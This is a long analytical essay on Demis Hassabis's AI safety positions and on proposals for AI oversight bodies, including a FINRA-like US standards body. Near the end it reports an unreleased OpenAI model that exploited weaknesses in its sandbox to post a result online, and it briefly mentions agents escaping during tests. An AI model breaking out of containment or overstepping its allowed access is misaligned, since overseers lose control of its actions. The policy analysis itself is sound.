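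To replicate a result, people outside Google would have to run the same test on the same model and get the same answer. The company made AlphaFold's predictions easy to check by putting 200 million of them online, with a confidence score for each part of a structure, and Hassabis says that three million researchers use them. A frontier model is much harder for outsiders to check, and the field has become less open. After interviewing Hassabis, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that a pullback in open research was limiting how fast AI could scale, and might act as a natural guardrail. Even if it does, it leaves fewer people able to find a mistake in a safety result.

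Openness about the tests also has a drawback, because developers who know the questions can tune a model to pass without making it any safer, which is a form of overfitting. In his July 2026 essay, Hassabis therefore wants an independent body eventually to write "held-out" tests that developers do not see. This is probably the best available form of replication for the most dangerous capabilities, but the public would have to trust the testers because the tests could not be published.

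A stopping rule is a decision, made before the results are known, about when to stop. The organisers of a drug trial write down in advance how much harm would end it, because people who have spent years on a drug are poor judges of when to give up. Google DeepMind has published part of such a rule. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. These thresholds work as a stopping rule only if something has to stop when a model crosses one. Hassabis's essay is vaguer, since it would let the new body coordinate a slowdown "if deemed necessary" but names no result that would make it necessary. "Cautious optimism" is vague in the same way, because it is hard to say what a cautious optimist would have to observe before he stopped building.

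### Whether there is time

Hassabis does not think developers are taking enough time. In the July essay, he is confident that people can deal with the technical risks, but only if they allow themselves "the time and space", and he adds that "as a field and as a wider society, we aren't doing that". So by his own account, the third thing the argument needs is currently missing. A year earlier, he told Fridman that there should probably be ten times as much effort on defining and addressing the risks.

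His October forecast of two to three years makes the shortage worse. If a careful study takes a year to design, run and repeat, researchers can complete two or three in sequence before the systems they are worried about arrive. Developers also keep replacing the models under study, so a model may be out of use before a study of it is replicated.

This is less of a problem for questions that can be tested quickly. A team can find out in days whether a filter blocks requests for weapons advice, and it can repeat the test on every new model. Questions about systems that do not exist yet take longer to answer. One is whether today's training methods would still produce an obedient model if the model were much more capable than its overseers. The experts Hassabis cites also disagree most about these slower questions.

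### What competition does to the method

A developer also has to be able to act on what it learns, and DeepMind faced this problem before ChatGPT existed. In early 2022 its researchers published work known as Chinchilla, which showed that developers had trained many leading language models inefficiently, and how to get more capability from the same computing power. Hassabis told TIME that an internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing would be unethical, because less scrupulous companies could use the result. He said one reason DeepMind went ahead was that "we weren't the only people to know".

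The procedure was much like the one Hassabis recommends, since the board considered a second-order effect before anyone acted, but the decision depended partly on what rivals already had. He reasoned similarly in 2025, when Perrigo asked him about the pledge he had obtained on joining Google that DeepMind's AI would never serve military purposes. The pledge no longer holds, and Google sells its AI to armed forces. Hassabis denied that he had compromised, said the world had become more dangerous, and pointed out that anyone could now use open models for anything. He may have been right both times. But a developer that reasons this way will hold something back only while it is ahead, and in a close race it will not often be ahead.

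Critics say that the scientific ideal did not survive competition. Much of the evidence comes from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis. A LessWrong *Book review* quotes its account of his early plan to gather elite scientists in a secluded research centre to work on safe superintelligence. DeepMind invited Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman to a meeting of its safety board, and in Mallaby's telling they used what they heard there to double-cross Hassabis through the founding of OpenAI. After ChatGPT became popular, Mallaby writes, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later Hassabis told him, "This is wartime." He seems to have said this in the spring of 2023, close to the extinction statement and before the Toronto talk about the scientific method. The Wire's review of the book lists the hope for a CERN-like body among several failed attempts at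 governance.

Hassabis concedes much of this. He said at Stanford that AI is developing in an environment that is far from ideal. He often describes the gap between his ideal and the industry's practice, so he can hardly be hiding it. He also told Perrigo that he was a scientist first and an entrepreneur second, "mostly because that's the fastest way to do things". Speed was therefore one of his reasons for working in a company even before the present race.

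A company in a race can still run good experiments, so the criticism is too strong if it means that none of the method survives. Hassabis told Fridman that researchers are already working to define the risks more precisely. Competition mainly takes away the freedom to wait for the results. That is a serious loss, because the point of the method was to understand a system before deploying it. A company that releases a model on schedule, whatever its researchers have understood, is doing something closer to ordinary product testing. The LessWrong reviewer also doubts Mallaby's apparent view that a race was inevitable, pointing out that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have agreed on nuclear treaties.

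### Influence from the frontier

Hassabis has given a reason for staying in the race that works as a reply to these critics, although he gave it while discussing with Fridman the very high salaries Meta was offering AI researchers. He said that people who really believe in the mission of AGI mostly want to be at the frontier "so they can help influence the way that goes", and added that Meta was not at the frontier at the time.

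The argument is that somebody will build AGI anyway, and that the developers who are ahead have the most say in how. They choose how to test their own models and see problems first. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that regulation should draw on the leading laboratories because they see what is "at the coalface". He also tries to stay on good terms with the heads of rival companies, and told the Lex Fridman Podcast that those relationships would matter for cooperation on safety "when things get even more serious". A critic who had left the industry would have fewer such contacts.

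But staying at the frontier takes speed, and a fast Google gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Those rivals can also make the same argument. If the leaders of several companies each believe they are the most careful, all of them will race for the sake of safety, and at most one of them can be right. The argument is also very hard to test, because nobody can observe how Google, or the industry, would have behaved without Hassabis.

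The observable evidence is mixed. Hassabis had enough influence to get AlphaFold's predictions released free, and he credits Google's executives with agreeing to it, but that decision did not require Google to fall behind in the race. He could not get the military pledge kept. Perrigo thinks the need for enormous computing power gives Google "more leverage over Hassabis than he might like to admit". In a passage that the Council on Foreign Relations quotes, Mallaby compares Hassabis with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who created the atom bomb but could not control its use.

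The LessWrong reviewer thinks Hassabis is wrong to try to be both Einstein and Ender Wiggin, the boy in a science fiction novel whose decisions settle a war, because being Ender is a full-time job. Hassabis also no longer runs the laboratory, so if being at the frontier gives anyone there influence over how carefully developers build AGI, Kavukcuoglu now has more of that influence.

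## Proposals for international bodies like CERN, the IAEA and the IPCC

If competition keeps any one company from slowing down, some outside body would have to hold all of them to the same rules. Hassabis has been describing such bodies since at least 2023, usually by comparing them with CERN, the IAEA and the IPCC.

About two dozen member states fund CERN, a laboratory near Geneva where thousands of physicists share accelerators that no university could afford. Its founding convention bars military work and requires it to make its results public. A CERN for AGI would be the joint laboratory that Hassabis described to Fridman, and its researchers would have less reason to race each other.

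Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect it. Inspectors count and weigh the material, install seals and cameras, and compare their findings with the state's records. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, which gives inspectors a definite amount to look for. The IAEA can report a cheating state to the UN Security Council but cannot punish it. An AI version of the agency would look for dangerous projects and check that developers kept to agreed limits.

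The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has scientists assess published research and does none of its own. Governments approve the summary line by line, but no country has to act on it. An equivalent for AGI would tell governments what experts agree on, and governments would decide what to do.

### Hassabis's versions

Hassabis first proposed a body like the IPCC, the least powerful of the three models. In October 2023, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit, he told the Guardian that oversight could start with something similar to it (Milmo, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, 2023). He said countries had taken too long to coordinate on climate change, and "We can't afford the same delay with AI" (DailyAI, *DeepMind’s CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis*, 2023). The comparison is a little awkward for him because the IPCC, founded in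 1988, did not prevent that delay.

He also wanted a body like CERN, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. At that stage he meant a laboratory for AI safety research, and he thought a body like the IAEA might one day audit developers.

Governments have since taken something like the first step, but not the harder ones. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, chairs the International AI Safety Report, which first appeared in full in January 2025, and the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI that August.

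By February 2025 Hassabis sounded less hopeful. He said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* that rules had "to be international", because otherwise "you'll get nations competing". He brought up climate change again, this time as a reason for worry, because there seemed to be less cooperation than before. In April he told Perrigo that he did not expect collective action on climate to come quickly enough to matter, and that new technology would have to solve the problem. If that is his view of climate change, where the scientific consensus is very strong, he can't expect a panel of experts to achieve much on its own for AI.

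Also in early 2025, he combined these ideas into his most complete proposal. A CERN-like project would do the most advanced AGI research as safely as possible, an IAEA-like institute would monitor unsafe projects elsewhere, and a body resembling the UN would let many countries decide how to use the results. The parts depend on each other because the joint laboratory can work slowly only if inspectors can stop others from moving fast, and the inspectors need rules that many governments accept. The proposal doesn't include a plan for getting countries to join these institutions.

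The CERN part had also changed. The laboratory proposed in 2023 was to study safety, but the new one was to work on AGI itself. Hassabis said he still wished for such a collaboration at Davos in January 2026, in an answer that *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces from Robert Wright's newsletter. By July he was calling for an American-led watchdog, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). If Washington agreed, this would be much easier to set up than a world body.

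### Four institutions in a 2023 paper

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published three months before the Guardian interview, covers these ideas in more detail. Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe worked for Hassabis at Google DeepMind, and their eight co-authors included Bengio and Miles Brundage, who was then at OpenAI. The paper lists the jobs that might need doing internationally and groups them into four possible institutions.

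| Institution | Precedents | Main job | Difficulties the authors list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | IPCC | Build expert consensus on risks and opportunities | Little existing research; political interference |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | IAEA; the civil aviation agency ICAO; the money-laundering watchdog FATF | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps check compliance | Slow standard-setting; persuading states to join; deciding which systems to cover |
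| Frontier AI Collaborative | The vaccine alliance Gavi; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Obtain or build advanced AI and share access to it | Spreading dangerous technology; poor countries lack more than access |
| AI Safety Project | CERN; the fusion project ITER | Do large-scale research on making AI safe | Getting access to companies' models; drawing safety staff away from companies |

The Commission would have less science to draw on than the IPCC. A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 scientific papers, whereas the science of advanced AI's risks was far less developed in 2023. If states nominated the Commission's experts, as they do for the IPCC, there would be no established discipline to protect the findings from national interests. Ho and colleagues thought that smaller and less formal panels might do better if AI kept moving quickly.

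The proposed Governance Organization could check compliance in several ways. The least intrusive is to have states or developers report on themselves, perhaps by registering large training runs. A more intrusive option is for the organisation to check whether each country has adopted and enforced good rules, as ICAO does for air safety. The most intrusive is to send inspectors into large data centres. It is harder to get states to agree to more intrusive checks.

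Ho and colleagues also suggest incentives for states to join. Members could get access to advanced AI or computing power, and they could refuse to import AI from countries without certification, much as states keep out flights from countries that fail ICAO's standards. Hassabis has offered less than this on the same question. The incentives work only if members have something outsiders need.

The paper gives little support to Hassabis's later idea of a CERN for AGI. Its CERN-like institution would study safety, using models that companies agreed to lend. The paper mentions building frontier systems only as a possible job for the Collaborative, and it questions whether that body could handle powerful general-purpose AI without spreading it. It also doesn't claim that its four proposed institutions are the best arrangement.

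### What an inspector would count

Nuclear accounting works because removing material reduces the stock. If a state secretly removes ten kilograms of plutonium, a careful inspector may notice the shortfall. An AI model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces, which are stored in a file. A thief can copy the file and leave the original unchanged, so inspectors could visit the developer every day and find nothing missing.

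Inspectors would do better to count chips, because training a frontier model takes a large data centre. Ho and colleagues point out that a small number of countries dominate both cloud computing and the supply of advanced semiconductors. They cite a 2023 proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit for a system of inspection. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on. Developers would keep enough records of each training run to show how it had produced those weights, and inspectors would check a sample of the chips against the records. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

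Inspectors would have to keep lowering the computing threshold to cover the same capability. According to estimates that Ho and colleagues cite, the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and inspectors would have to watch many more data centres. Running a copied model also takes far fewer chips than training one. Chip inspections could therefore show who was training frontier models, at least for some years, but they would be a poor way to find out who had stolen one.

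Some scholars question the nuclear comparison. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a weapon. Ian Stewart, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2023 that the IAEA might not be the best model for regulating AI. Horowitz's point is a good reason not to inspect AI in general, since no agency could supervise everything that people do with electricity. It is a weaker objection to inspecting only the few largest training runs, because uranium has peaceful uses too, and the IAEA spends much of its time at civilian sites. But it would be hard to keep separating the runs that matter from the rest, because, as Ho and colleagues observe, models at the frontier one year are outdated and widely available the next.

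Mauricio Baker, who studied the history of nuclear arms control for a 2023 report, defended the comparison. He concluded that checking an AI treaty need be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors had already managed, if governments prepared for it. They would need to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing commercial or military secrets, and to start an incomplete inspection system early so that they could extend it quickly once the political will existed. Baker was writing mainly about AI that needs thousands of specialised chips, so his optimism, like Shavit's scheme, depends on AI continuing to need them.

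The two sides disagree less than they first seem to. Baker's case rests on the hardware, which inspectors can count, unlike the model itself. The comparison with the IAEA is most useful for controlling who builds AGI and least useful for controlling who has it afterwards. An IAEA for AI would do little to reassure someone who thinks the main danger will come from stolen or freely available models.

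### One more laboratory, or the only one

CERN never had to displace a company, because a giant particle accelerator would have given a business nothing to sell. AI companies, by contrast, already own the data centres, employ most of the people a joint laboratory would want, and earn money from the results.

If governments set up a joint laboratory to build AGI without restricting the companies, it would be one more competitor, and a cautious one would probably fall behind. A laboratory that worked only on safety would need access to the companies' models. Ho and colleagues warn that companies might refuse, because visiting researchers could copy the weights or learn how to build a similar system. They propose giving researchers different degrees of access. People who test a model for dangerous behaviour can often do so with the same kind of access that customers have. People who study its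 internal workings need the weights, but may be able to use an older model. The laboratory might still do harm by drawing safety researchers away from colleagues who are building new systems.

A joint laboratory that replaced the companies' frontier work would deal with the race directly, but governments would have to stop private firms from training their most valuable products and then trust a single organisation with AGI. Hassabis's phrase about completing "the final steps" together suggests something in between, in which companies compete until AGI is close and then combine. Someone would have to decide when AGI was close, and a company that thought it was ahead would have a strong reason to say that it wasn't.

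There may also be too little time to set up such a laboratory before AGI. The physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory in December 1949, the convention that founded CERN took effect in 1954, and its first accelerator started in 1957. Hassabis's October forecast leaves two to three years. Governments can move faster than they did on CERN when they are frightened, and an AI laboratory could rent computers instead of digging tunnels, but governments would still face much the same long negotiation over who pays and who decides.

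### If a leading state refuses

The nuclear precedent is weaker on this question than people who cite it usually admit. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. A bigger problem is that the treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to place all their nuclear material under inspection. An AI treaty on those terms would require full inspections in countries with no frontier developers, but not in the United States and China, which have most of them. The same five powers hold vetoes in the Security Council, so reporting offenders there might not lead to any action.

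The United States and Britain have already refused a much milder request. At the Paris summit in February 2025, they would not sign a communiqué that critics, according to Axios, had already faulted for lacking enforceable commitments. The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, said there that "pro-growth AI policies" should come before safety, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

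In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission came closer to proposing an IAEA for AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In a joint statement, they supported mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

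The willing countries could still act as a club. If they refused to buy uncertified AI, companies elsewhere would have to get certified or lose those customers. Google sells almost everywhere, so this rule could influence it even if the United States never joined. The rule would do little about a model that a company or an army trained for its own use, and the leaders' statement was partly a response to agents that had escaped during tests, before anyone had bought them. Ho and colleagues add that a small club can decide quickly but may find it harder to bring in other countries later. Hassabis's worry about "nations competing" also remains, since a country may stay out because it hopes to win.

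### What Google has signed

Google decides which existing agreements to join, and its record of joining them is mixed. It would be unfair to judge Hassabis's advocacy by whether an IAEA for AI exists, because Google can't create a treaty.

Google signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, though signing does not show that it has kept them. In July 2025 it said that it would sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Meta had refused to do. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, complained that the code and the law behind it could slow Europe's development of AI. Signing gives Google a way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act more than it adds a new duty, because companies that decline to sign must still obey the Act. In September 2026 "the labs", presumably including Google, also signed a voluntary accord at the White House, according to VandeHei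 and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

Google is on neither of two lists of signers of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched on 9 November 2026. The first list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six states and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, now including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that Meta, the United States and China had also not signed.

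Developers who signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised to have ways of shutting a model down, including during training and internal use, and to work towards internal governance with independent oversight. The declaration sets no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked enforcement power. Its commitments are much weaker than the inspections Hassabis had proposed the year before.

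Google does not seem to have explained publicly why it didn't sign. It may have been deferring to the US government, but that explanation is weak because three of its main American rivals signed even though their government did not. Google's lawyers may have disliked the promise of "strict compliance" with standards that national authorities set or recognise, because those standards could change after the company had signed. That would fit Shah's account of how wary Google's managers are of commitments. Or Google may not have decided in time, since the Canadian government said that the declaration was still open to new endorsements. These explanations are all guesses, and a missing signature on a voluntary text is weak evidence about how Google behaves. But it does make it harder to believe that Google wants international oversight as much as Hassabis does.

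Three weeks later, Hassabis endorsed a different international plan. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always control AI. He wants a deal at the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Hassabis shared the statement and wrote that human oversight and adaptable safety standards were vital, according to 凤凰网's *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026).

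Almost anyone can support the principle that humans should stay in control, but Burnham's practical demands were more specific. He wanted people to be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, developers to be open about the risks they find, and independent experts to be able to test the most powerful models. Companies that signed the Paris Call had already accepted versions of all three. Hassabis said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right", which leaves room for Google to negotiate over each demand.

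## The 2026 proposal for a US standards body

On 14 July 2026, while he was still chief executive of Google DeepMind, Hassabis published an essay on frontier AI proposing an American "Standards Body" that would test the most capable models before their release. His international plans needed many governments to agree, but this one could begin with the US government alone. He had spent months briefing the Trump administration, the heads of rival laboratories and European officials, and he told Axios that he wanted the body to be working "before year-end".

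### A regulator that the industry pays for

He took the idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, monitors each day's trading for manipulation and insider dealing, licenses people who work in securities and settles disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Federal law generally requires firms that sell securities to the public to belong to FINRA, so brokers can't simply leave if they dislike its rulings.

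Hassabis gives a practical reason for copying this arrangement. The Standards Body would have to hire some of the world's best technical people and pay for the computing power for large-scale tests, so he thinks industry would have to provide most of its money. He also wants tests that keep up with the models, and a private body could rewrite them much faster than Congress could amend a law.

Events in June gave him another reason. An export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis told Axios that the treatment of Anthropic was "a bit of a wake-up call". The review he proposes could take longer than Anthropic's negotiation, but a company would know about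 it in advance and could plan a launch around it.

The politics also favoured a body like FINRA. In *A FINRA for AI?*, a critical assessment for Fortune, Kahn (2026) points out that the Trump administration had repeatedly said it did not want to license AI. Trump was perhaps most likely to approve a regulator that was at arm's length from the government, voluntary at first and free to the taxpayer.

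### Who would belong, and who would run it

The Standards Body would choose benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) and set thresholds on them. A model that met the thresholds would be "Frontier-class", and any organisation with such a model would be a "Frontier Lab". The rule would apply to open and closed models from any country. Models below the thresholds would be exempt, and Hassabis expects this exemption to cover the work of start-ups and universities.

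He would encourage Frontier Labs to publish model cards with technical details, maintain strong internal cybersecurity, vet key staff and put enough resources into safety and security research. These practices would apparently remain optional even after testing became compulsory, because the only later requirement he describes is that models pass the tests.

In the essay he asks for a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. He told Axios that independent members, including Turing Award winners, would form a majority and sit alongside people from industry and government. He does not say who would appoint them.

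### One model's way through the process

Suppose a company has finished training a model called Heron and plans to release it on 1 June. If Heron scores below the thresholds on the qualifying benchmarks, the process ends and the company can release it as it likes. If it scores above them, it is Frontier-class, but nobody can block its release yet. Hassabis does not say who would run these benchmarks, and a company that ran its own might not try hard to get a high score.

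The company then shares Heron with the testers, on 2 May at the earliest. Hassabis writes that labs would share models "up to 30 days before release", which sets no minimum, so sharing Heron on 30 May would also comply. (Kahn summarizes this as "at least 30 days", a much stricter rule.) Sharing would be voluntary at first, so the company could also release Heron on 1 June without any review.

If the company does share Heron, the testers look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories where national security is involved. They also run Heron as an agent and watch for signs of deception or attempts to bypass its guardrails. They check that the company digitally watermarks AI-generated images and that Heron's reasoning is in words people can read.

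Suppose the testers find that Heron will guide a novice past a difficult step in making a pathogen. In the voluntary stage, they can tell the company, which can fix the fault, postpone the release or release the model anyway. Publishing the finding would put some pressure on the company, but Hassabis does not say whether the testers could publish it.

In the mandatory stage, the same finding would keep Heron off the US market until the model passed. This is the only point in the design where someone other than the developer could clearly block a particular model. The ban would cover US deployment, so the company could apparently still sell Heron abroad or use it in its own research.

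Suppose Heron passes, and users discover a critical vulnerability in July. The company would be expected to work with the Standards Body to fix it. Hassabis does not mention a power to order the company to withdraw Heron. If the company had published the weights, withdrawing the model would not affect copies already downloaded.

Finally, the Standards Body could coordinate a slowdown among all the Frontier Labs if the situation became serious enough. This would affect Heron's successors more than Heron. The body would be well placed to do this because it would already be in regular contact with each lab, but Hassabis specifies neither a trigger for the slowdown nor a penalty for a lab that refused.

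All of these checks come late, since Heron's developer may have been using it internally for months before the testers see it. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was told to post a result on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but was running in a sandbox, a closed environment that kept it off the wider internet. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox, then posted the result. OpenAI paused the model's deployment and built new safeguards. A review in the last month before release would have come too late to prevent this. OpenAI has since added an earlier check. OpenAI's model Astra had to go through an alignment evaluation before more of the company's staff could use it, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026).

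### The executive order of June 2026

The government had already started on a review of its own. On 2 June, six weeks before Hassabis published his essay, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber abilities.

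Both the order and the essay contain the phrase "up to 30 days", but Hassabis's period ends when a model is released, while the order's ends when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", who may receive it well before the public does. The government could therefore see a model earlier than Hassabis's testers would. But it would choose models only for their cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology might never qualify. The order also doesn't require models to pass any test.

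Some officials had wanted a longer period of access than the signed order allows. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), a draft that the White House rejected in May would have allowed up to 90 days. Some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days.

Nothing in Section 3 of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, but the order does not prohibit compulsory testing. Officials therefore can't use that section to block a release, though Congress could still pass a law that lets them. Hassabis's mandatory stage would need such a law. The freeze on Anthropic's models shows that the government already has other ways to stop a release when officials are alarmed enough, although the export controls it used were not designed for testing AI.

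### Praise from rivals

Most of the industry's leaders liked the proposal. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", and so did Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI partly out of fear that Google would control very powerful AI. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, and Suleyman, who now runs its AI division, both endorsed it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Kahn adds that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation.

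The heads of the three leading laboratories disagreed about who should have the final say. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block models from its first day. In a Financial Times article on 1 July, Altman had proposed an international forum led by the United States. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would share the technology with countries and companies that followed its rules. Hassabis's proposal required the least of companies at the start, which may help explain why so many of their leaders could support it.

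Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that administration officials were also considering an independent regulator with industry input. 华尔街见闻's *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop the plan and that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. The new body would answer to the SEC. Kahn explains that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation and supervise it. That is a good legal reason to choose the SEC, though its staff are experts in securities, not AI. Officials had not yet decided what the body would test or what role the SEC would have in regulating AI companies.

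### Would the industry capture it?

Many critics' first objection is that testers paid by AI companies may become reluctant to fail them. Kahn looks for evidence in FINRA's record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokers who fund it. When it gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting thought that at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers. The testimony of Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, is harder to discount. He said that FINRA's fines were too low and that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply.

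Hassabis's best reply is the independent majority he described to Axios. But public members already outnumber industry members on FINRA's board, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy. They report a continuing worry about "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest. They also compare the plan with credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated. That arrangement undermined public trust during the 2008 financial crisis.

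They propose splitting up the work and its funding. Only funders outside the industry would pay for deciding what "safe" means, while AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment. This answers the objection better than a board majority does, because a company could help pay for the tests without paying the people who set the pass mark. Someone would still have to find the outside money, and the arrangement is more complicated than the body Hassabis proposed.

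A well-run Standards Body would have early access to unreleased models from every leading laboratory, and Nguyen and his colleagues expect it to become one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage. Hassabis asks Frontier Labs to protect themselves but does not discuss how the body would protect what they give it.

### Smaller and open-source developers

Google can afford the lawyers and security staff that certification would require, but a start-up might struggle to. Axios reports a fear that rules meant to make AI safer could protect the biggest companies from competition. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, give open-source developers seats on the board and let any organisation become a Frontier Lab by building a good enough model. He told Axios that the Frontier Lab title would be a "prestige kind of asset".

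These are reasonable answers for most start-ups, which aren't building anything near the frontier. They are less convincing for a small company that reaches it, which can't pay for a security team with prestige. The costs might still be worth imposing, since a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company makes it.

Critics of industry capture mostly overlook another problem with the exemption. Hassabis wants the qualifying benchmarks to keep pace with advances in AI. If that means raising the thresholds as the best models improve, a model that was Frontier-class in 2026 could be exempt two years later even though it is just as dangerous. Yet he told Axios in July that within 18 months, open-source models that no government could control might have today's cyber capabilities and pose much graver biological and nuclear threats. Testing only the strongest current models would miss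 some of the models he is worried about. The Standards Body could avoid this by keeping some thresholds fixed at the level where an ability becomes dangerous, but it would then have to test many more models, including some from the smaller developers he wants to exempt.

### Would testing ever become compulsory?

Yoshua Bengio accepted that there were practical reasons to start with a voluntary system. But in a comment quoted by Fortune, he said "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. He also called for independent audits of whether companies had met the standards.

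Hassabis writes that formalisation "could quickly follow" once the tests prove "effective and robust", but he sets no date and does not say who would judge the tests. A company that wanted to keep the scheme voluntary could always argue that the tests needed more work, and it would often be right. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy say there is no settled science of how to assess frontier models. Benchmarks saturate, meaning that most good models reach the top score and the results no longer distinguish them. A certificate issued once may also become inaccurate as the developer changes the model.

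Bengio's demand would be easier to meet if the condition were about the danger as well as the tests. For example, a legislature could require sharing from a fixed date and set the pass marks later. The testers would see every frontier model while still learning how to judge such models. Under Hassabis's plan, they would learn only from the models of companies that chose to take part.

### What had happened by December 2026

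The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action.

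The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been talking privately before Amodei publicly called for cooperation on testing and auditing on 12 September. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on an idea from Hassabis, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Google was thus helping to build something like the Standards Body, which went beyond what Hassabis had committed it to by signing an essay.

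The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the first details of the plan on 24 September. The companies hoped to open their own organisation, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would accredit outside auditors. 李 adds that the working group had not decided whether the organisation should test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does some testing. People in the group had discussed Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, among others for a leadership post, and Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, as a possible scientific adviser. They had not yet approached everyone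 they had discussed.

By early December there was no sign that either version had opened. The companies' timetable left them a few more weeks to meet Hassabis's deadline, but a body launched by then would use his name for the frontier and lack the federal supervision he had asked for. Brokers obey FINRA because the law requires them to belong to it and the SEC backs its rules. The companies had not said what their authority could do to a member that ignored it, and Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments.

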